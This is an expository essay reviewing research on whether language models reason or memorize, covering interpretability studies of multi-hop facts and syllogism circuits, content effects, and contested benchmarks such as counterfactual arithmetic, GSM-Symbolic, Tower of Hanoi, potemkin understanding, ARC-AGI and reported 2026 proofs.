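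The models might have stored the facts in a form useless for reasoning, or the facts might not have reached the layers that do the reasoning. To find out which, Dai and colleagues copied a model's activations for the name in the question from one layer into another while it was answering the same question. This adds no information from outside the model. With the best choice of layers, accuracy on chained questions rose to between 18% and 54%, depending on the model and subject. Copying activations for an unrelated fact helped much less. In one model, accuracy was 11% without copying, 18% with the unrelated fact and 54% with the right one.

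The 54% is an upper limit, because the team chose the layers by checking which ones produced correct answers. Even so, the models had usable information that they weren't using. Copying activations from early or late layers into middle ones worked best, which suggests that the middle layers do the chaining and that the new facts reach them too late or in the wrong form. Dai and colleagues then added a training goal that made the middle layers resemble the later ones. Without any copying, this nearly doubled accuracy on chained questions in two Qwen models and raised it by about 20% in two Llama models.

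The finding is relevant to what Beckmann and Queloz call state-of-the-world understanding, which requires stored links between features. These models had learned the link from the gene to the drug, but they usually couldn't use it unless the question named the gene. A person who could answer only the two separate questions would know both facts without connecting them.

### Logical form and plausible content

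Facts can also interfere with reasoning. In a *syllogism*, a conclusion follows from two premises because of their form. For example, if all A are B and all B are C, then all A are C. The argument is valid whatever the letters stand for, even if the premises are false.

Kim, Valentino and Freitas (2024), in *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models*, studied how GPT-2 Medium completes "All A are B. All B are C. Therefore, all A are". They found a circuit that works in roughly four steps:

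1. Some components find the earlier words "A are" and promote what followed them, which is B. This is the wrong answer.
2. Others detect that B appears in both premises.
3. One component uses this information to suppress B.
4. Later components carry C to the end of the sentence, where it becomes the model's answer.

The model did worse when the team disabled the circuit, but did as well as before when they disabled every attention component outside it. The circuit also worked when they replaced the letters with numbers or wrote "Each A is B". The circuit therefore responds to the form of the argument and not to particular words, which is good evidence against recall.

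The circuit is weaker evidence that the model has grasped the logic. Kim and colleagues describe the process as correcting an error, not applying rules of inference as an expert would. As they describe it, the circuit detects a repeated term without checking that the conclusion follows, so the model might also wrongly answer C after "All A are B. All C are B". The model reached 60% accuracy on only four of the 15 valid forms they tested, and it scored 4% on one form.

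The team then replaced the letters with real words. The circuit was still necessary, and when the premises were true, as in "All men are humans. All humans are mortal", it was also sufficient. When the premises were false, as in "All pilots are people. All people are blond", keeping only the circuit no longer restored the model's performance. Other components, which seem to carry knowledge about the world, also affected the answer. The choice between "people" and "blond" shouldn't depend on whether the argument is about pilots. With letters, changing the subject made almost no difference on average, but with real words it often weakened the model's preference for the right answer. So the circuit still works with real words, but other components interfere with its result.

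Larger models have a similar weakness when they judge whether an argument is valid. Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, tested Qwen2.5-32B on syllogisms with true and false conclusions:

| | True conclusion | False conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Valid argument | 100% correct | 61% correct |
| Invalid argument | 68% correct | 98% correct |

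They measure the *content effect* as the drop in accuracy when plausibility points to the wrong answer, which would be zero for a model that ignored content. Accuracy falls by 39 percentage points for valid arguments and about 31 for invalid ones, an average of 35.

Bertolazzi and colleagues found a direction in the model's activations that separates arguments it labels valid from those it labels invalid, and another that separates statements it labels true from those it labels false. The two directions are similar, averaging between 0.53 and 0.64 on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. Directions from two other yes-or-no tasks were much less similar to the one for validity, which suggests that the first two don't simply stand for "yes". When the team pushed the activations towards "true", the model labelled more arguments valid. Models in which the two directions were more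 alike also tended to show larger content effects.

Changing a model's activations can reduce the problem. Valentino, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Content Effects on Reasoning in Language Models Through Fine-Grained Activation Steering*, shifted the activations of Llama 3.1 8B in a direction that separated its correct judgments from its biased ones. Its content effect fell from 31 points to 14, and its accuracy rose from 78% to 85%. The same fixed change didn't help two of the other models, but adjusting the change for each argument could help where the fixed one failed.

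Letting the model write out its reasoning works better still. This reduced the content effect from 35 points to 10 in Qwen2.5-32B, and from 21 points to 1 in Qwen3-14B, a model trained to reason at length. As with long sums, a weakness in a model's immediate answers may not affect the answers it gives after working through the problem.

### Can a system understand if it also uses shortcuts?

Beckmann and Queloz think that the mixture of general mechanisms and cruder ones significantly affects how far we can trust language models. When a student solves several problems by a sound method, we expect the student to solve the next one too. But if a model has both a sound method and a shortcut, its past successes may have come from either, and the next problem may be one where the shortcut gives the wrong answer.

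When Qwen2.5-32B answers syllogism questions immediately, it does worst on valid arguments with surprising conclusions and invalid arguments for conclusions people already believe. These are also the cases where people most need help with logic.

One reply is that using shortcuts doesn't rule out understanding, because people mix methods too. The psychologist Robert Siegler studied how young children add small numbers and found that the same child would sometimes remember an answer, sometimes count up from the larger number, and sometimes do something else. A child might use different methods for the same sum on different days. People also let plausibility affect their logic. *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (2022) compared people with language models on three kinds of reasoning problem and found similar patterns in both.

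This reply is right that a mixture doesn't rule out understanding, but the two human examples differ. Remembering and counting are two ways of answering the same question. In Siegler's account, children usually rely on memory when they are confident of the answer and use the slower method, counting, when they aren't. Judging plausibility answers a different question, whether the conclusion is true, and it interferes with the logic even when the logic alone would have given the right answer. A person or model that accepts bad arguments for plausible conclusions has a gap in its understanding of validity.

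So the important question about a mixed system is which method prevails when they give different answers. The shortcut harmlessly saves computation if the general method usually prevails, but if the shortcut prevails, the system can't rely on its general method. The shortcut prevailed in the image network with random labels until Merullo and colleagues edited it. Dr Benchmark and Dr Decode could both accept this test. Dr Benchmark would write questions on which the methods give different answers, and Dr Decode would check which mechanism produced each answer.

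### One verdict or many

Beckmann and Queloz argue that we should ask which mechanisms a particular model uses for a particular task, rather than where language models as a class belong on a scale from memorization to understanding. The experiment on OLMo-2 supports this, since a single edit nearly eliminated recitation and left logical reasoning intact. A verdict on the whole model would have to average the two. Siegler warned about a similar mistake. When he averaged children's times across all their answers to addition problems, they seemed always to count up from the larger number, although they were using several methods.

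We can still reject some claims about a whole model. For example, the measurements of storage capacity show that a language model can't just be storing its training text. It's much harder to establish a positive claim that covers everything a model does.

But even one task can be too broad for a single verdict. GPT-2 Medium's circuit is enough for syllogisms with letters but not for those with false premises, and OLMo-2's facts about cities survived an edit that removed many of its facts about companies. We could divide the tasks further, but if every question became its own task, we would lose what makes understanding different from a list of correct answers. The models that learned about IGFBP3 would pass if we tested each fact separately, even though they couldn't put the two together. A useful verdict therefore has to cover a stated range of cases, including some in which the shortcut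 and the general method give different answers and some that require the model to combine what it knows.

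## Why behavioral tests of language models remain contested

Testers rarely know exactly what a language model was trained on, so they have difficulty writing questions on which its shortcut and its general method would give different answers. Researchers have tried several designs since 2023 and found failures that look like memorization with nearly all of them, but critics have usually had a reasonable reply.

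### Familiar tasks under unfamiliar rules

In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) took 11 tasks that models did well on and changed a rule in each. For example, they asked for sums in base 9, where a column carries at nine instead of ten, so 25 + 46 is 72 rather than 71. A model should get these sums right only if its method for addition works beyond base 10.

A model could also fail because it hasn't grasped the new rule. The team therefore added easier check questions, such as which number comes after a given one in base 9. These are some of GPT-4's scores when they told it to think step by step:

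| Task | Usual rule | Changed rule | Check question, changed rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add two-digit numbers (base 10, then base 9) | 98% | 39% | 90% |
| Judge whether a chess opening is legal (then with knights and bishops swapped) | 88% | 54% | 100% |
| Work out what a Python program does (then with lists that start at 1, not 0) | 74% | 25% | 91% |
| Judge whether a conclusion follows (then from premises that defy common sense) | 99% | 83% | 97% |

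The chess result is close to the 50% that guessing would give.

The study's best evidence for memorization is that GPT-4 did better with common rules than with rare ones. Programmers use base 8 and base 16 far more than base 9, although base 9 is closer to base 10 than either. GPT-4 scored 60% in base 8 and 74% in base 16. Base 16 is hardly easier than base 9, since it needs letters for six of its digits.

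On the other side, GPT-4's 39% on base-9 addition is far above chance, and its score rose to 88% when Wu and colleagues showed it 16 worked examples. There are 5,184 pairs of two-digit numbers in base 9, so the examples can't have supplied the answers. Wu and colleagues also suspect that people would do worse under unfamiliar rules if they had to hurry, though they didn't test any people.

"Reasoning or Reciting?" acknowledges that its base-9 addition test could be unfairly hard or unfairly easy. Sums in base 9 have slightly more digits on average, which may make them harder. But the training data probably included some base-9 arithmetic, and nobody outside the companies behind the models could check how much. The paper concludes that reasoning and reciting coexist, which fits the mixture of mechanisms that Beckmann and Queloz describe.

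### The same problem with different numbers

A simpler way to test for memorization is to change the details of a published question. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) did this with GSM8K, a popular collection of school math problems. They suspected *contamination*, meaning that the training data included test questions. They turned 100 problems into templates and generated 50 versions of each with new names and numbers. In a separate test, they added a clause that sounded relevant but didn't affect the answer.

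| Model | Original problems | New names and numbers | Irrelevant clause added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 87% | 79% | 22% |
| Phi-3 mini | 85% | 81% | 18% |
| GPT-4o | 95% | 95% | 63% |
| o1-preview | 96% | 93% | 77% |

Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that the models were matching patterns from their training data and not reasoning formally.

Drops in score when problems are given new names and numbers have turned out to be weak evidence of memorization. Some of the drops are no larger than the random error in a score of 90% on 100 questions, which is about three percentage points. Nearly all of the 25 models tested did better on the original problems, but they all answered the same 100, so they would all have benefited if those happened to be slightly easier than the new versions.

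Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, found that this was partly true, because the new versions contained larger numbers. They retested 20 open models with a statistical method that allows for some templates being harder than others. Only eight models showed a significant change, and the size of the numbers accounted for the change in four of those. Mirzadeh and colleagues now accept that the drops they reported aren't significant under their critics' assumptions, but they defend their own assumptions. A drop that isn't significant may still be real, so contamination remains possible for some models.

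Długosz and colleagues didn't retest the problems with irrelevant clauses, where GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 32 points, far too much to be chance. In one problem, someone picks kiwis over three days, and five of the last day's kiwis are smaller than average. Several models subtracted those five. A defender could say that school problems rarely mention irrelevant facts, so the models made a sensible guess about what the question's author wanted. That defense is weaker for o1-preview, which took 10% off when a problem listed today's prices, mentioned that prices were 10% lower last year, and asked how much to pay now.

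*Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, 2026) expanded the same 100 problems into 4,473 tests of increasing severity and gave them to four models that were already old by then. The stronger models coped well with rewording, and Gemini 2.5 Flash also coped with irrelevant sentences. But all four fell below 80% of their usual accuracy when the problem came with conflicting instructions, such as an order to ignore part of it. They also tended to calculate an answer when a problem's premise was impossible.

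Accepting an impossible premise is better evidence of poor understanding than obeying a conflicting instruction, because a model that obeys the instruction may understand the math but misjudge which instruction to follow.

### Puzzles that grow

Contamination may also have affected harder tests. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) point out that people did better on the 2025 edition of AIME, an American math competition, than on the 2024 edition, whereas models did worse. The 2024 questions had been public for longer, so the models may have seen some of them in training.

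Shojaee and colleagues used puzzles that they could make larger without changing the rules. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks, the shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so five disks take 31 moves and eight take 255.

"The Illusion of Thinking" tested reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, on the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the puzzle with five disks almost every time, but the models began to fail at seven or eight, and with more disks their accuracy fell to near zero. Around that point they also wrote less working, although they had room for more. Giving them the solution procedure didn't help, which counts against the view that they understood the puzzle and had trouble only with finding a solution.

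Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, made three objections:

- A model needs about 10 tokens to write each move. With 13 disks there are 8,191 moves, which is more than fits in the 64,000 tokens that some of the models could write.
- Some versions of another puzzle, River Crossing, had no solution. In this puzzle, pairs of actors and agents cross a river, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own is there. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) gives the condition: for N pairs and a boat that holds k people, a solution exists only if k ≥ 4 or N ≤ 2k − 1. A boat for three can therefore take at most five pairs across, but Shojaee and colleagues had tested six or more.
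- When Lawsen asked for a program that prints the solution, several models nearly always succeeded with 15 disks, though he ran only a few trials.

Shojaee and colleagues then dropped the River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs and the Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks, and their main result still held. With eight disks, models typically made their first wrong move around move 40 of 255, long before they could run out of space. They also doubt that writing a program shows much, because standard programs for the Tower of Hanoi are probably in the training data and a model could have recalled one.

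A better defense is that even rare errors make long solutions likely to fail. If a model gets each move right 99% of the time, independently, it will complete 31 moves 73% of the time, 255 moves 8% of the time, and 1,023 moves (ten disks) almost never. Its accuracy would collapse even though its method never changed. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) found that this kind of account fits the data. It also tested models on a version of the puzzle with the disks' labels shuffled to make memorized solutions useless, and their accuracy collapsed in the same way.

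A constant error rate doesn't explain all the results. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made its first mistake earlier with 12 disks than with ten. The models also mostly failed at River Crossing with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves. With 99% accuracy per move, they would have solved it 90% of the time. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that the models had seen few examples of this puzzle, since larger versions are probably rare on the web. But River Crossing also offers more choices at each step, so it may be harder for reasons unrelated to memory.

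Newer models still fail, but at higher levels of difficulty. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) covers nine kinds of puzzle. GPT-5 Pro reached the fifth or sixth level of difficulty on most of them, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet typically failed between the first and third levels on the puzzles that needed long plans or had many constraints.

Tools make a larger difference. *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026) gave two leading models problems that require long chains of reasoning. Without tools, each got 3 of 100 right at a depth of 127. On deeper problems, one got 1% right without tools and 88% when it could write and run code.

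Shojaee and colleagues argue that success with tools should not count as evidence of understanding, just as a student who uses software to solve an integral hasn't shown that they understand integration. Chen and colleagues offer a way around this dispute by distinguishing a *trained system* (the model alone) from an *embedded system* (the model together with resources such as a calculator or the internet). Only the embedded system can solve the long problems, so people who disagree about whether "the model" understands them may be talking about different systems.

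### Correct definitions, wrong examples

An exam asks only a few questions, but we trust it because people misunderstand things in predictable ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so one or two questions will expose the mistake. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) make this argument formally in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*.

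"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" calls a set of questions a *keystone* if any person who answers all of them correctly must understand the concept. For a keystone to work on language models, they must misunderstand concepts only in ways that people do. A model that answers every keystone question correctly and still gets the concept wrong has *potemkin understanding*, named after the fake villages supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great.

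To look for it, they asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, such as slant rhyme and the sunk cost fallacy. The definitions were right 94.2% of the time. When a model had defined a concept correctly, they asked it to use the concept:

| Task | Wrong answers |
|---|---|
| Decide whether something is an example (guessing gives 50%) | 27.5% |
| Produce an example | 40% |
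| Edit something so that it becomes, or stops being, an example | 40% |

In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, then completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme. When asked whether the word rhymed, it said no.

These results give good reason to think that a correct definition is weaker evidence of understanding when it comes from a model than when it comes from a person. It is less clear that the models' errors are unlike human ones. Many students can define the sunk cost fallacy and still fail to spot it in a long personal story, and some of the test items were Reddit posts of that kind. Mancoridis and colleagues give examples of mistakes that they think no person who understood the concept would make, but they didn't give the tasks to people, which is a serious gap because their argument depends on that comparison.

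Another test measured whether a model's answers were consistent. The model first produced an example or non-example of a concept, then classified it in a separate conversation. GPT-4o's two answers conflicted about 32% of the time, compared with 1.5% for o3-mini, a reasoning model. This suggests that letting a model reason before answering removes much of the inconsistency.

o3-mini did worse on a second procedure. Models answered new questions on subjects where they had already succeeded, then graded their own answers, and o3-mini's grades were wrong about a third of the time. Mancoridis and colleagues treat every disagreement between an answer and its grade as a misunderstanding, because one of the two must be mistaken. But a badly worded question or a careless reading could also cause a disagreement.

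### Puzzles with a new rule each time

ARC-AGI, a set of colored-grid puzzles for testing fluid understanding, avoids some of these problems. Its creator, François Chollet, argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that developers can get a high score on almost any fixed task with enough training data. He therefore gave each puzzle its own rule, so remembering the answers to earlier puzzles doesn't help.

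For years, skeptics could cite low scores on these puzzles. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet et al., 2025) reported that OpenAI's o3 scored 3% on a harder version in May 2025. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8%, according to results from the organization behind the test, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

Defenders can say that the models now work out unfamiliar rules from a few examples, which skeptics said they couldn't do. Skeptics can use Chollet's own argument from 2019. Although each rule is new, the format is public, and a developer can generate any number of similar puzzles for training. The rules may also combine a limited stock of ideas, such as symmetry, counting and filling in shapes, which a model could learn from practice.

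Results on the next version, ARC-AGI-3, offer some evidence for each side. When it appeared in March 2026, leading models scored under 1%, although people could solve all of it. Eight months later, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with a test setup adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the standard one. The rapid rise is hard to explain by old training data, but the gap of about 30 points shows that part of the perfect score depends on the test setup.

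The rise from 3% to 95.8% refutes the claim that language models can't solve such puzzles. But the score doesn't show whether they solve them by a general ability to find rules or by extensive practice with grids.

### A proof that nobody had written

A model's training data can't include the solution to a famous unsolved problem. The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, was such a problem until November 20, 2026. That day Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude, as the newsletter Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof was written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean community certified it as correct the next day.

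This is the hardest case for the view that language models only memorize. Claude can't have recalled the proof, because there wasn't one.

A skeptic can still maintain that Claude recombined known methods. Mirzadeh and colleagues had described this possibility two years earlier. They argue that models can search for and match abstract reasoning steps from their training data, which is more than memorizing words but still falls short of formal reasoning. They cite research by Dziri and colleagues, who found that the training data are much more likely to contain the whole chain of calculations needed for part of a problem when models get the problem right than when they get it wrong. Each step of a new proof could similarly have a precedent.

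If Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, the proof may well combine only known methods, but so do most human proofs. The hard part is choosing the steps. If a proof has 50 steps and there are 100 known methods to try at each, there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible sequences, so nobody could find the right one by combining methods blindly and checking the results in Lean. Something has to guide the search. Mirzadeh and colleagues define logical reasoning as using logical steps to reach a *novel* goal, and they emphasize novelty because it separates reasoning from memory. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis would clearly be novel. A skeptic would have to argue that Claude chose the steps by imitation, which is a claim about how Claude works and not about whether it had seen the answer.

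Another reply is that Claude had help. Alpöge guided the approach until, as he put it, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). Chen and colleagues would call the pair a *distributed system*, which can understand something that neither part understands alone.

The objection that a model merely repeats what it has read doesn't work for every recent result. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* that a Claude model had found, with no human input, the core of an algorithm that refutes the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The hypothesis said that 3-SAT, a logic problem, takes exponential time to solve in the worst case. Many published results had assumed it was true, so a system that merely followed the literature would have been misled.

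The proofs matter less to someone who thinks understanding requires more than the right answers and the right computation. Searle could cite a Lean proof as an ideal example of his point, since the computer checks it purely by the form of its symbols. The proofs also provide little evidence about other tasks, where the same model may still rely on shortcuts.

### What modular addition had that language models lack

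Researchers could settle the dispute about modular addition because they could test every sum, knew which sums were new to the network, and agreed on the rule. The tests of language models lack at least one of these advantages.

| Test | Can we try every case? | Do we know what the system saw in training? | Is there an agreed rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition modulo 113 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Two-digit addition in base 9 | Yes, 5,184 sums | No | Yes |
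| Problems with an irrelevant clause | No | No | Not always, since readers may disagree about what is relevant |
| Tower of Hanoi | No, there is no largest puzzle | No | Yes for the moves, but not on whether a program counts |
| Defining and using concepts | No | No | For a haiku, more or less; for a psychological bias, experts have to judge |
| ARC-AGI-2 | No | No | Usually, one intended rule per puzzle |
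| Riemann hypothesis | It is a single case | Not fully, but no proof existed | Yes, Lean checks each step |

Without a closed set of cases, a failure may be limited to an unusual part of the subject, and a success may not extend beyond the questions asked. Each side can then say that the cases favoring it are typical. Without an agreed rule for judging answers, the two sides can agree on what the model answered but disagree about whether it was a mistake, as with the kiwis.

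The biggest problem is that researchers often can't see the training data, which makes both successes and failures hard to interpret. A skeptic can suspect that a model succeeded because it had seen something similar, while a defender can suspect that it did worse on rare tasks only because they were harder. With the training data, researchers could search for similar examples and compare the model's performance on equally difficult tasks that it had seen more or less often.

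The training data for some models, such as OLMo and Pythia, is public, but these models are much weaker than the ones people argue about most. Wu and colleagues tried open models in 2023 but dropped them because the models followed instructions too poorly to be tested.
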